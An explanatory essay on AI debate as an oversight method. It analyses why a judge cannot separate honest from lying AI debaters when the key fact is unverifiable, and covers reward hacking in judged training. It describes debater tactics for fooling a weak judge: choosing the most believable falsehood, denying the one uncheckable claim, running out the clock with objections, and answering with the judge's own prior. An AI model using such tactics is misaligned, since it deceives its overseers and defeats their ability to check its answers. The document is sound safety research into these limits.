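# How judges decide AI debates over facts they cannot check

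## AI debate and the facts a judge cannot check

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people overseeing them. Two systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most later work starts from their version.

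The judge does not need to know the answer in advance. The debaters are meant to narrow a hard question down to a point small enough for the judge to decide alone. This fails when that point is a fact that the debaters know but the judge cannot check.

### How the game works

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge looks at the question, answers and statements, and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater can gain only what the other loses, and each tries to maximise its probability of winning. The judge follows a plain-language instruction. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

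"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

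By this point the judge has looked at very little of the question, and nobody has compared the beaches or the price of flights. The possible arguments about the holiday form a tree, in which each reply branches off the statement it answers, and the debate has followed a single path down it. The small claim at the end of that path is called the leaf claim, and the judge decides it directly. Here the leaf claim is about how long an expedited passport takes, which the judge can look up.

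Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Once training is over, a user can take the answer and skip the argument. Training rewards debaters for winning, so if the judge regularly makes the same mistake, they learn to say whatever wins because of it.

The method depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope for an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

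One illustration shows why this might hold. Two people debate whether a photograph that the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who is telling the truth, says that a small rectangle in the photograph contains the cat's green eye. To explain the green, Bob says that the animal is a dog lying in grass and that the rectangle contains a blade of it. Alice answers that a blade of grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie to support the last one, and eventually one of his lies will contradict something the judge can see.

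The forum post *The limits of AI safety via debate* records an exchange between its writer, who began as a sceptic of debate, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The writer imagined trying to persuade someone from the year 1800 that you had played a video game that morning. Shah replied that the listener would not need to understand electricity, only to find your claim about it more plausible than your opponent's. The two eventually agreed that whether debate works depends on whether lies are easier to refute than to tell. Shah's reply is much less reassuring if nothing said in the debate can improve the listener's sense of what is plausible.

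### Why anyone would want an AI to argue with another AI

People can train an AI to do easy tasks by showing it what to do. For somewhat harder tasks, they can at least recognise success. Few people could program a robot to do a backflip, for example, but they can tell whether it has done one. Debate is for even harder tasks, where a person could examine a bad answer and not notice what was wrong with it.

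*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and write up the most surprising one as if it had been planned from the start. A busy supervisor could easily miss that, but a second AI rewarded for finding fault has a reason to look for such problems. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

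Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP that a more ambitious goal is for an overseer to be able to learn everything the model knows. If a model is planning something its users would object to, it has information about the plan, and a good enough method would extract that information. Barnes called it "a scary position" to face a model that knows a great deal it isn't telling you.

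Debate has since become a working training method, at least in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using verdicts from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the stronger model submitted solutions without a critic, it soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which closed roughly 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. The result is encouraging, but it comes from mathematics problems, which contain all the information the judge needs.

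### Long calculations and missing observations

A judge may be unable to answer a question because the work is too long, or because the judge never saw the evidence that would settle it. Debate has a good remedy for long work but may have none for unseen evidence.

The first example is a long calculation that the judge cannot do, counting the prime numbers below 2<sup>30</sup> (a little over a billion). Irving and colleagues would have Alice state the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves must be false too. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob picks again. After thirty rounds the range has shrunk to one number, and Alice is committed to a claim about whether it is prime. The judge tests that number, so a few additions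 and one test are enough to expose a false total.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem covering PSPACE, a very large class of problems. The prime-counting debate ends with a test that the judge can do without help from either debater. Given enough time, the judge could in principle have answered the original question alone too.

Suppose someone tosses a coin and both debaters see how it lands, but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues remark in passing that there is no useful way to debate heads or tails "if the coin is never revealed." A faster judge would do no better. Breaking the claim into smaller ones would not help either, because the judge did not see the details, such as whether the coin rolled to the left before it settled.

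The remark comes from a discussion of questions too big to show to a judge, such as one about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of the picture, provided a revealed piece cannot be a lie. Their own experiment met this condition. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters could choose but not alter. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and each had to declare its digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

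In the cat-and-dog game, each player may reveal one true pixel, and this option helps the judge even when nobody uses it. If Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can reveal that spot and win. If he doesn't reveal a pixel, he in effect concedes that she is telling the truth. The judge can therefore rely on many unchecked statements because a player could have checked them, but has no such assurance about the hidden coin.

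A judge's lack of knowledge does not by itself make a debate fail. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes debates in which the debaters are more capable than the judge from debates with information asymmetry, in which they have seen material that the judge has not. Many experiments of the second kind use a reading-comprehension test called QuALITY. The judge never reads the full text, but the debaters can supply short verified quotes from it, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes, so the judge still has some reliable evidence. Debates are harder to judge when they depend on an unverifiable fact, which is a claim that is true or false but that the judge cannot check by observation, by calculation or through a trusted source during the debate.

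Most of the theory concerns judges who lack computing power, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) say they think this emphasis is misplaced. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest search problems, however intelligent its software. If an AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve them, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. On this view, AI's advantage over people will lie largely in knowing facts that people haven't learned.

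The argument is a little hasty, since an AI could be far better than us at calculating answers to everyday problems without ever solving the worst cases. But its conclusion seems at least half right. AI agents already read far more than their supervisors do, and some of what they read is gone by the time anyone asks about it.

Barnes described a case that falls between the two. Suppose a model has found, over a long period of training, that one way of tackling physics problems tends to work better than another, and its opponent claims the reverse. With a record of how each training example went, they could settle this like the prime count, by repeatedly halving the set of examples until they reached a single one on which they disagreed. Neither has such a record, so a question that a long calculation could have settled now depends on missing observations.

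### The overwritten log

The same thing can happen when a company's nightly backup fails. Two AI agents that look after the servers, Alice and Bob, both read the backup software's log. By the time the administrator asks about the failure, newer entries have overwritten the log, and there is no other copy. Alice blames a failing disk, while Bob blames an expired password. Their argument soon comes down to a single leaf claim, that the log showed a disk error, which Alice asserts and Bob denies. One of them is lying, and the administrator has to pick a winner without being able to check the log.

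More debate will not narrow Alice and Bob's dispute any further. When two physicists each allege a flaw in the other's reasoning, Barnes suggests that the judge let the debaters take a small penalty to choose which flaw to examine, since they know which one is real. That rule would not help Alice and Bob, because they already agree on exactly where they disagree, and the evidence on that point is gone.

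The judge's prior is the probability the judge gives a claim before hearing the debaters. Suppose the administrator has watched many disks die and puts the probability of a disk error in the log at 80%. The base rate is how often claims of this kind are true. If only one failed backup in five at this company leaves a disk error in its log, the base rate is 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses the example of a doctor, who should consider how common a disorder is among similar patients before reading too much into a test result. A sensible prior would stay close to the base rate, but nothing guarantees this, and the administrator may never have seen the company's figures.

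Evidence changes a prior by way of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The sum is easiest in odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it in a single line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. To apply the rule, we can extend the original story so that the administrator also knows the drive's own error count, which hasn't gone up since the day before. If the log did show a disk error, an unchanged count would be surprising but possible, because a faulty controller can cause errors that the drive never registers. We'll assume the probability of an unchanged count is 10% in that case and 80% if the log showed no disk error. The likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 80%, or 1/8.

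4/1 × 1/8 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one in three. The administrator started out fairly sure that Alice was right and now leans towards Bob. Someone who had started from the base rate, at odds of 1 to 4, would have finished at 1 to 32, or about 3%.

Without the error count, the administrator has only the two statements. If a debater would make a statement whether or not it was true, that statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Careful reasoning cannot make up for the missing evidence. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right, but a judge without that bias would still not have the log.

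We would want a debate here to have two properties that Li and colleagues define, completeness and soundness. Completeness requires that when a claim is correct, the debater defending it can win by being honest, whatever the opponent does. Soundness requires that when a claim is incorrect, an honest opponent can defeat it with overwhelming probability, whatever the other debater does. So Alice must be able to win if the log did show a disk error, and Bob must be able to win if it did not. An administrator who stays at 80% and rules for the more likely side will choose Alice in both cases. This satisfies completeness but not soundness, because Alice wins even when she has made up the error. With a prior of 20%, the administrator would choose Bob in both cases, and Alice could not win even by accurately reporting what she had read.

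## Why assertion and denial leave the judge with the prior

Alice's role is to argue for the disk error, and she will assert it whatever the log showed, because conceding would lose her the debate. Bob will deny it for the same reason. Both statements therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the administrator's estimate stays at 80%.

Extra detail helps the judge only if it is harder to invent than to remember. Alice might add that the error appeared at 2:14 in the morning and involved the second drive. She could be repeating what she read in the log, but if the log showed no error, she could still pick a time and a drive that sound right. An AI that has read thousands of logs will be good at that.

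The administrator might instead treat Alice and Bob like ordinary colleagues, who usually tell the truth. Suppose Alice's claim alone would triple the odds of a disk error. If the administrator trusts Bob equally, his denial divides the odds by three, so the two statements cancel and the answer is again 80%.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey describe the general pattern using log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which turn multiplication into addition. When the pieces of evidence are independent, the judge's final log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the strength of each argument for the claim, minus the strength of each argument against it. When neither side has any evidence, the final log-odds equal the prior log-odds.

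A weak point of this account is its assumption that the debaters would say the same things whatever the log showed. Perhaps Alice gives more detail when she is lying, and a shrewd administrator could learn to notice. We need an argument that still works when honest and dishonest debaters sound different.

### The same game in both states of the world

We can derive a stronger result here using only standard game theory. Alice has to argue that the log showed a disk error, and Bob that it didn't. Both know the truth, and each cares only about winning. Either can say anything, true or false, with no penalty beyond its effect on the verdict. Before the debate, the administrator settles on a rule for turning a transcript into a verdict, and both debaters know the rule. It can be as elaborate as we like and might involve follow-up questions, coin tosses or a suspicion of too much detail, but it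 can use only what is in the transcript.

Suppose first that the log did show a disk error. Alice chooses a plan for what to say at every point in the debate, depending on what has come before, and Bob does the same. Their two plans and the administrator's rule determine the probability that the administrator upholds the claim. Alice wants this probability to be high, and Bob wants it to be low. We can put the probabilities in a table, with a row for each plan Alice could follow and a column for each of Bob's.

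Now suppose the log showed no disk error. Alice and Bob can each still say everything they could have said before, so the table has the same rows and columns. Its numbers are also the same, because each pair of plans produces the same transcript and the rule gives that transcript the same verdict. The debaters are therefore playing the same game whether Alice is honest or lying.

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, v. Alice has a strategy, possibly involving chance, that wins with probability at least v whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that holds her to at most v whatever she does. A debate with a limit on the number and length of its statements is finite, so the theorem applies. Two identical games have the same value, so if both debaters play as well as possible, the administrator upholds the claim with probability v whether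 it is true or false.

This argument also covers the shrewd administrator. Alice may have two equally good opening statements and happen to use one when honest and the other when lying. Someone who knew this could infer the truth from the transcript. But if the administrator changes the rule to exploit the habit, the new rule produces a new table, which is again the same in both states of the world. Alice then has a reason to drop the habit, and the new value applies equally to true and false claims.

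We can now calculate how often the administrator is right. Let p be the base rate, the proportion of such claims that are true. The administrator is right when the claim is true and the verdict upholds it, or when the claim is false and the verdict rejects it:

accuracy = p × v + (1 − p) × (1 − v)

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, with weights v and 1 − v. A weighted average of two numbers can't be larger than both of them, so

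accuracy ≤ max(p, 1 − p)

where max(p, 1 − p) means whichever of the two is larger. The administrator can reach this limit by ignoring the debate and always choosing the likelier side. No judging rule can do better, however long the debate goes on.

The limit also holds however well the honest debater plays, as long as the liar plays well. When the claim is false, Alice is the liar and can guarantee that she wins with probability at least v. When it is true, Bob is the liar and can keep Alice's probability of winning to at most v. In this game, the liar can make any statement an honest debater could use as a refutation. Irving and colleagues had hoped that lies would be harder to tell than to refute.

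The result also shows that completeness and soundness trade off. An honest Alice wins with probability v, and an honest Bob with probability 1 − v. Because these add up to 1, a judge who gets better at upholding true claims of this kind gets worse by the same amount at rejecting false ones.

### What happens over a hundred backups

Suppose Alice and Bob debate 100 failed backups at another company, where the log shows a disk error in 70 cases and something else in the other 30. An administrator who knows that 70% of failures leave a disk error, and who wants to be right as often as possible, will side with Alice every time.

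That administrator is right in 70 cases out of 100. The other 30 are all the cases in which Alice lied, and Bob lost every one of them despite telling the truth. Alice wins whether or not she is telling the truth, so the debate has perfect completeness but no soundness.

Other rules spread the mistakes differently:

| How often the judge upholds "disk error" | Right when there was a disk error | Right when there was none | Right overall |
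|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 30% |

Upholding the claim 70% of the time lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, though it may seem fairer to Bob because it matches the verdicts to the probabilities. It could still be sensible if some mistakes are much worse than others. The administrator might even choose the bottom row if overlooking an expired password would leave the company without backups for a month, while someone would notice and replace a failing disk within a day anyway.

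So far the administrator has known the base rate. Suppose instead that the administrator believes disk errors are rare at this company and has a prior of 30%. The transcripts don't change that belief, so Bob wins every time. The administrator is right in 30 cases out of 100, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the original story, where the prior was 80% and the base rate 20%, the administrator is right one time in five.

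If the administrator has to name a winner, the verdict depends only on whether the prior is above or below 50%. Priors of 55% and 99% lead to the same verdicts. A judge whose prior is on the same side of 50% as the base rate reaches the best possible accuracy, even if the prior is badly exaggerated, while a judge whose prior is on the wrong side gets the worst accuracy in the table.

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as someone who starts from a prior that differs from the true distribution but updates it correctly on whatever the debate reveals. Enough evidence can eventually outweigh the error in the prior, but if the debate reveals nothing, the judge's verdict will carry the same error.

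Alice could object that disk errors are common at this company. If the administrator can look up past failures, this objection is very useful, and may help more than any argument about the missing log. If those records are also gone, Bob will deny the claim, and the administrator will have a second fact that they can't check.

### Giving a probability instead of a winner

Much of the trouble comes from making the administrator pick a side. An administrator who could report a probability would say 70% in all 100 cases, and the log would have shown a disk error in 70 of them. These reports would not mislead anyone about the individual backups, although they would add no information about them.

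One common way to score such a report is to take the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and square it. Lower scores are better. If the administrator always reports the probability r, the average score is

average score = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

With a base rate of 0.7, a report of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average. Reporting complete certainty in a disk error scores 0.30, and reporting 0.3 scores 0.37. The first term is the uncertainty that only the log could remove. The second term is the error added by a wrong prior, and unlike with a verdict, its size depends on how far the prior is from the base rate.

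A technician who is told that there is a 70% chance of a disk error will probably replace the disk and check the password as well, but one who is told only that Alice won might not think about the password until the next backup fails.

Having the judge report a probability does less to improve the debaters' incentives. To discourage a losing debater from taking wild gambles, Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the negative of that score. An administrator who is 70% sure Alice is right could give her 0.4, which is 70% minus 30%. But Alice would get 0.4 whether the disk error was real or made up, so this reward would not train her to be honest. Penalties or a right to abstain would change the payoffs further.

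### Cheap talk

Economists have studied similar problems for decades under the name cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender and that the listener can't verify. In the classic paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel consider one sender who knows something and one receiver who has to act on the sender's message. They find that the sender in effect divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in.

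Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to guess it as closely as possible, but the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would exaggerate them. With a single message, the sender can credibly reveal at most whether the number is above or below 0.3.

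The receiver then guesses the middle of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the truth is exactly 0.3, the sender would like a guess of 0.4, which is halfway between the two guesses, so both messages are equally good for the sender. Below 0.3 the sender prefers the lower guess, and above 0.3 the higher one. The sender therefore has no reason to lie about the range, and the receiver learns which range contains the truth.

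This works because the sender and receiver partly agree, since both want a higher guess when the truth is higher. Alice and the administrator don't agree even partly, because Alice wants a verdict of "disk error" whatever was in the log. Wolitzky points out that cheap talk conveys nothing in any equilibrium when the sender always wants the same one of two actions. He says the same of games in which the sender's gain is always the receiver's loss. That second condition differs from the zero-sum rule in debate, which sets the debaters' interests against each other but doesn't specify the judge's.

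Crawford and Sobel's model has only one sender, and debate adds a second. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied a decision maker who hears in turn from two experts who both know the truth. When the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both is always better than consulting one, even if neither would reveal anything alone. The published version (2001) adds that a chance for rebuttal may bring out the whole truth.

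This result doesn't carry over to the debate about the log. These experts care about how far the decision is from the one they want, and the decision maker can choose any point on a scale, so an expert may prefer an honest, moderate outcome to a worse one on the other side. The debate about the log has only two outcomes, and each debater always prefers their own. Krishna and Morgan find that two experts with sufficiently extreme biases reveal nothing, together or separately, and a debater who cares only about winning is about as biased as an expert can be. Rebuttals don't help, since our derivation already allowed any number of them.

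Another way to get the truth from two senders is to punish them both for disagreeing, which Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders." The receiver believes their reports if they match and otherwise does something both senders hate. Neither sender can then gain by lying while the other tells the truth. The administrator can't do this, because any verdict against Alice favors Bob. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, makes the same point about any decision between two alternatives.

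Vaccari's model is the closest of these to the argument over the log. Two equally informed senders with conflicting interests advise a decision maker who has to choose between two alternatives. When the senders lose nothing by lying, one possible equilibrium is that the decision maker ignores them and follows the prior, and no equilibrium leads to the correct choice every time. Some information can still get through, because the senders care about the truth to some extent. Both want an alternative that is overwhelmingly better, and the decision maker may be able to learn whether there is one. Alice and Bob never want the same verdict, so the judge doesn't get even this limited information.

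In the cheap-talk models, the receiver hears the messages and then does whatever seems best. Our administrator could instead commit to a rule in advance, even one that would seem wrong once the debate was over. Wolitzky notes that a receiver who can commit has more outcomes to choose from. The accuracy limit holds even for an administrator who can commit, so it also holds for one who waits until the end to decide how to judge.

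### When the truth makes a difference

The tables for the two states of the world were identical because neither the debaters' options nor their payoffs depended on what was in the log. If either does depend on it, the judge may be able to do better than the prior.

Suppose, for instance, that winning is worth 1 to each debater and telling a lie carries a penalty of k. Alice and Bob simultaneously state what the log showed, and either may concede. The administrator accepts any answer they agree on and tosses a coin if they disagree. A lie now gives the liar a 50% chance of winning. If k is more than one half, the penalty outweighs the expected gain, so both debaters tell the truth and the administrator is always right.

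Smaller penalties for lying improve accuracy less. Suppose the base rate is 70% and the penalty for a lie is slightly more than 0.1. The administrator can side with Alice in 90% of disagreements. Bob would then have only a 10% chance of winning by lying, so he concedes whenever the log did show a disk error. Alice still lies when the log didn't show one, but she now loses 10% of those debates, which raises accuracy from 70% to 73%.

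The administrator can't penalize lies during the debate, since that would require knowing which statements were lies. Something else has to discourage lying, such as a later audit or training that makes the debater less likely to lie.

Vaccari studies costs that grow with the size of the lie, and finds that any such cost rules out an equilibrium in which nobody communicates. If the decision maker ignored the reports, the senders would avoid the cost by telling the truth. But then the reports would be informative, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Some misreporting still happens in every equilibrium, although in the more plausible ones that Vaccari studies, both senders tell the truth when the facts are sufficiently one-sided.

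A second sender may not always help, even when senders lose something by lying. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, compare one biased news source with two that have opposite biases. Under the method they use to choose among the many possible equilibria, the second source improves the reader's decisions if it loses enough by lying. It restrains the first source but also adds distortions of its own. A sufficiently sceptical reader can sometimes learn more from one source than from two. For AI debate, this suggests that adding an opponent is no substitute for ensuring that debaters lose a lot by lying.

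The debaters might also be better at arguing for the truth. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model for both debaters so that they are about equally strong, but two copies of one model could still argue more convincingly for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports such an effect. Its experiments included subjective questions, and the debaters knew only a little more than the judge, so the effect could be quite different for something like the log.

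Even a real advantage for honest debaters may be too weak to change a verdict. Suppose the honest debater is the more persuasive one 60% of the time. A persuasive performance by Bob then has a likelihood ratio of 40% divided by 60%, or 2/3. At a base rate of 70%, the odds of a disk error begin at 7 to 3:

7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9

This is a probability of about 61%, so the administrator still rules for Alice. If Alice had been more persuasive, the probability would have risen to about 78%. The difference is useful to a judge who reports probabilities, but it doesn't change the verdict of a judge who only names a winner. Persuasiveness could change verdicts only if the honest debater were more persuasive over 70% of the time.

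Training could also gradually remove the advantage, because a debater whose lies are slightly unconvincing has an incentive to improve them. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which they say would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute." That wouldn't help much with the log, because Bob already knows when Alice is lying and his difficulty is convincing the administrator.

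Finally, a claim may have consequences that the judge can check. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) analyses a judge who commits to a rule in advance, as ours did, and also calculates each side's chance of winning as the value of a zero-sum game. In their model, however, the truth limits what each debater can say.

In the main example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum wage increases have tended to help or harm productivity. Two economists with opposite views each submit four historical cases, and the politician checks all eight. One side has 32 genuine cases to choose from and the other has only 8, so both can easily find four, but the politician doesn't know which side has more.

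The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their name. This has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to satisfy it. An economist with 32 cases can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, while one with 8 cases has only 70 ways. Heckett and Conitzer show that a more elaborate rule, which favours randomly selected sets of cases, picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time, provided each economist knows which cases the other could use. If the economists could invent cases without being caught, both would have the same options, and the politician would again pick the right one only 50% of the time.

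Our derivation also assigned the sides, which forced one debater to lie. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. Irving and colleagues assigned the sides in their experiment because, if an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty must be the best strategy. If Alice and Bob can choose, neither has to lie, but this gives them no reason to tell the truth. If the administrator tosses a coin whenever they disagree, an honest answer does exactly as well as any other. If the administrator thinks a disk error is more likely and rules accordingly, both should answer "disk error", whatever they read in the log.

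## How a dishonest debater chooses a falsehood

The question "What made the backup fail?" has many false answers, so a dishonest debater can look for the one that the administrator will find easiest to believe. A yes-or-no question about the log leaves no such choice because it has only one false answer.

### One true cause and nine false ones

Suppose the log recorded a single cause, and Alice names it. Bob may name any of k false causes, such as a full disk, an expired password or a network fault. The administrator can't check either answer and rules for the one that seems more plausible.

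To see how much this choice helps Bob, we can give every cause a plausibility score between 0 and 1. A false cause gets a random score, with every value equally likely. The true cause gets the highest of m scores drawn the same way. If m is 1, the administrator finds the true cause no more plausible, on average, than a false one. A larger m means the administrator has better instincts.

If Bob names a false cause at random, there are m + 1 random scores in play, and m of them belong to the truth. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so Alice wins with probability m/(m + 1). For m = 3 this is 75%. If Bob instead looks through all k false causes and names the most plausible, Alice has to beat every one of them:

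probability that the truth wins = m / (m + k)

With m = 3 and nine false causes, Alice's chance falls to 3 in 12, or 25%, even though the administrator is just as perceptive as before. The truth has an average score of 0.75 and a random falsehood averages 0.5, but the best of nine falsehoods averages 0.9.

| Administrator's instincts | One random falsehood | Best of 3 | Best of 9 | Best of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
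| m = 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| m = 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| m = 9 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 8% |
| m = 27 | 96% | 90% | 75% | 21% |

An administrator needs m = 27 to side with the truth 75% of the time against the best of nine falsehoods. The same administrator would prefer the truth to a random falsehood 96% of the time.

So far only Bob has lied. If both debaters can name any cause, both will name the most plausible of the ten, which is the true cause 25% of the time. The administrator could do just as well without a debate by guessing the cause that sounds most likely.

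The example leaves out two complications, one that reduces Bob's options and one that adds to them. The scores of similar falsehoods aren't independent, because an administrator who doubts one kind of network fault will probably doubt the others. Nine similar falsehoods therefore give Bob fewer chances to be believed than nine unrelated ones would. But Bob can also go beyond a fixed list by varying the time, the drive and the wording of the error message until the story sounds right, which may give him thousands of options.

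### Why good instincts stop working

A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely are true. Suppose the administrator, with m = 3, became well calibrated by settling ordinary disagreements between colleagues. The colleague who was wrong in those disagreements had made an honest mistake, which we can treat as a false cause picked at random.

Now two debaters name causes that score 0.9 and 0.6. The chance that the true cause has a score close to x is proportional to x², while for a random falsehood it is the same at every x. The odds that the higher-scoring cause is the true one are therefore

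0.9² / 0.6² = 2.25

or a probability of 69%. If the liar has picked the best of nine falsehoods, the chance that the falsehood scores close to x is proportional to x⁸ instead, and the odds become

(0.9² × 0.6⁸) / (0.6² × 0.9⁸) = (0.6 / 0.9)⁶ ≈ 0.09

This is a probability of about 8%. A score of 0.6 is ordinary for a true cause, but the highest-scoring of nine falsehoods rarely scores that low. The administrator's 69% was right for honest mistakes, but it is badly wrong for claims that someone chose because of their scores.

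A judge who knows about the selection could rule for the *less* plausible answer. The judge would be right 75% of the time until Bob noticed and began naming the least plausible falsehood he could find. After that, the judge would be right in about one debate in 220.

Bob also has a strategy that no rule based on these scores can beat. He picks three of the nine false causes at random and names the most plausible of them. Its score, like the true cause's, is then the highest of three random draws, so an administrator who relies on the scores can do no better than a coin toss. The same limit applied to assertion and denial when both answers were equally likely.

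### Choosing where to disagree

Some falsehoods are plausible but easy to check. A full disk is a poor choice for Bob if the administrator can see that there is plenty of space, and so is an expired password if the account settings show the expiry date. A four-second network fault may leave no trace. If six of the nine false causes would have left visible traces, Bob has only three to choose from, and Alice's chance rises from 25% to 50%. Being able to check some false causes helps the administrator even when nothing can confirm the true one.

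Bob can also choose which part of Alice's story to attack. Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. This keeps debates short, but it also lets a liar accept every claim the judge can check and deny the one claim the judge can't.

Suppose Alice's true account depends on five facts that only she and Bob observed. Each fact gets a plausibility score in the same way as the true cause, with m = 3, and the administrator disbelieves any claim that scores below a half. Only one true claim in eight scores that low, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or 49%. If any do, Bob will choose one of them to deny.

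Irving and colleagues worry that a dishonest debater could open with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The opponent's rebuttal may then rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They hope that people can judge well enough to overcome this, or could learn to with practice, and they treat this as a question to test by experiment.

Kovařík and Carey also describe the tactic of raising objections that take longer to answer than to make. Bob might mention that some versions of the backup software report disk errors that never happened. Alice then has to use a turn explaining that this server runs a corrected version. If Bob has enough such objections, the debate ends before Alice can answer them all, and a judge who has run out of patience goes with a first impression.

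### What debaters should answer in feature debate

Kovařík and Carey also have a mathematical model, called feature debate, for predicting what debaters will answer when they are free to choose. In this model, a possible world is an endless list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The true answer to a question is also a number from 0 to 1, and it depends on these features. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 or 0.

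Both debaters know every feature of the actual world. The judge has only a prior, which gives a probability to each possible world. The debaters name their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge updates on each revealed value. The judge's final estimate is the average answer across the worlds that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities. The judge ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal, the same mistake the administrator made with the scores of 0.9 and 0.6.

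The payoffs depend on this final estimate:

Alice's payoff = |estimate − Bob's answer| − |estimate − Alice's answer|

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. Each debater therefore wants an answer close to the judge's final estimate, wherever the truth may be.

Lemma 8, the result on optimal answers, considers a debate in which both debaters have named their answers. The debater with the higher answer reveals features that raise the estimate, and the other reveals features that lower it. Even if both play perfectly, the final estimate can depend on who goes last, because nobody can respond to the final argument. Let L be the final estimate when the debater pushing down goes last, and H the final estimate when the debater pushing up goes last. L is never higher than H.

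Kovařík and Carey prove in Lemma 8 that the optimal answers are exactly those from L to H, by comparing the possible positions of the two answers. When a coin toss decides who starts, a debater's expected payoff is proportional to how much farther the opponent's answer is from this interval than the debater's own. A debater can't control the opponent's answer, so the best plan is to choose any answer in the interval.

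The interval may not contain the truth. If it runs from 0.6 to 0.7 and the true answer is 1, an honest debater will lose on average to one who answers 0.65.

If nothing the debaters reveal can change the judge's estimate, L and H both equal the prior mean, which is the judge's estimate before the debate. The prior mean is then the only optimal answer. For an administrator who gives a disk error a probability of 80%, that answer is 0.8. An honest debater loses to an opponent who answers 0.8, and loses by more when the truth would surprise the administrator more. The honest answer is 1 if the log showed a disk error, which loses by 0.2, and 0 if it did not, which loses by 0.8.

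Both debaters will therefore answer 0.8, a figure they take from the administrator's own prior, whatever they read in the log. An administrator who doesn't understand the incentives could find their agreement reassuring, since both systems had seen the evidence.

A false answer can be a debater's best choice even when the debaters have plenty of true evidence to reveal. Kovařík and Carey give an example that we can restate with eleven tossed coins. The question is whether the number of heads is odd, and each debater may reveal ten coins. Seeing ten doesn't help the judge, because the last coin is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Neither debater can reveal all eleven alone, and either can refuse to help the other do it. The judge's estimate of the probability that the number is odd stays at one half, so both debaters should answer one half, although the true answer has to be 0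 (even) or 1 (odd).

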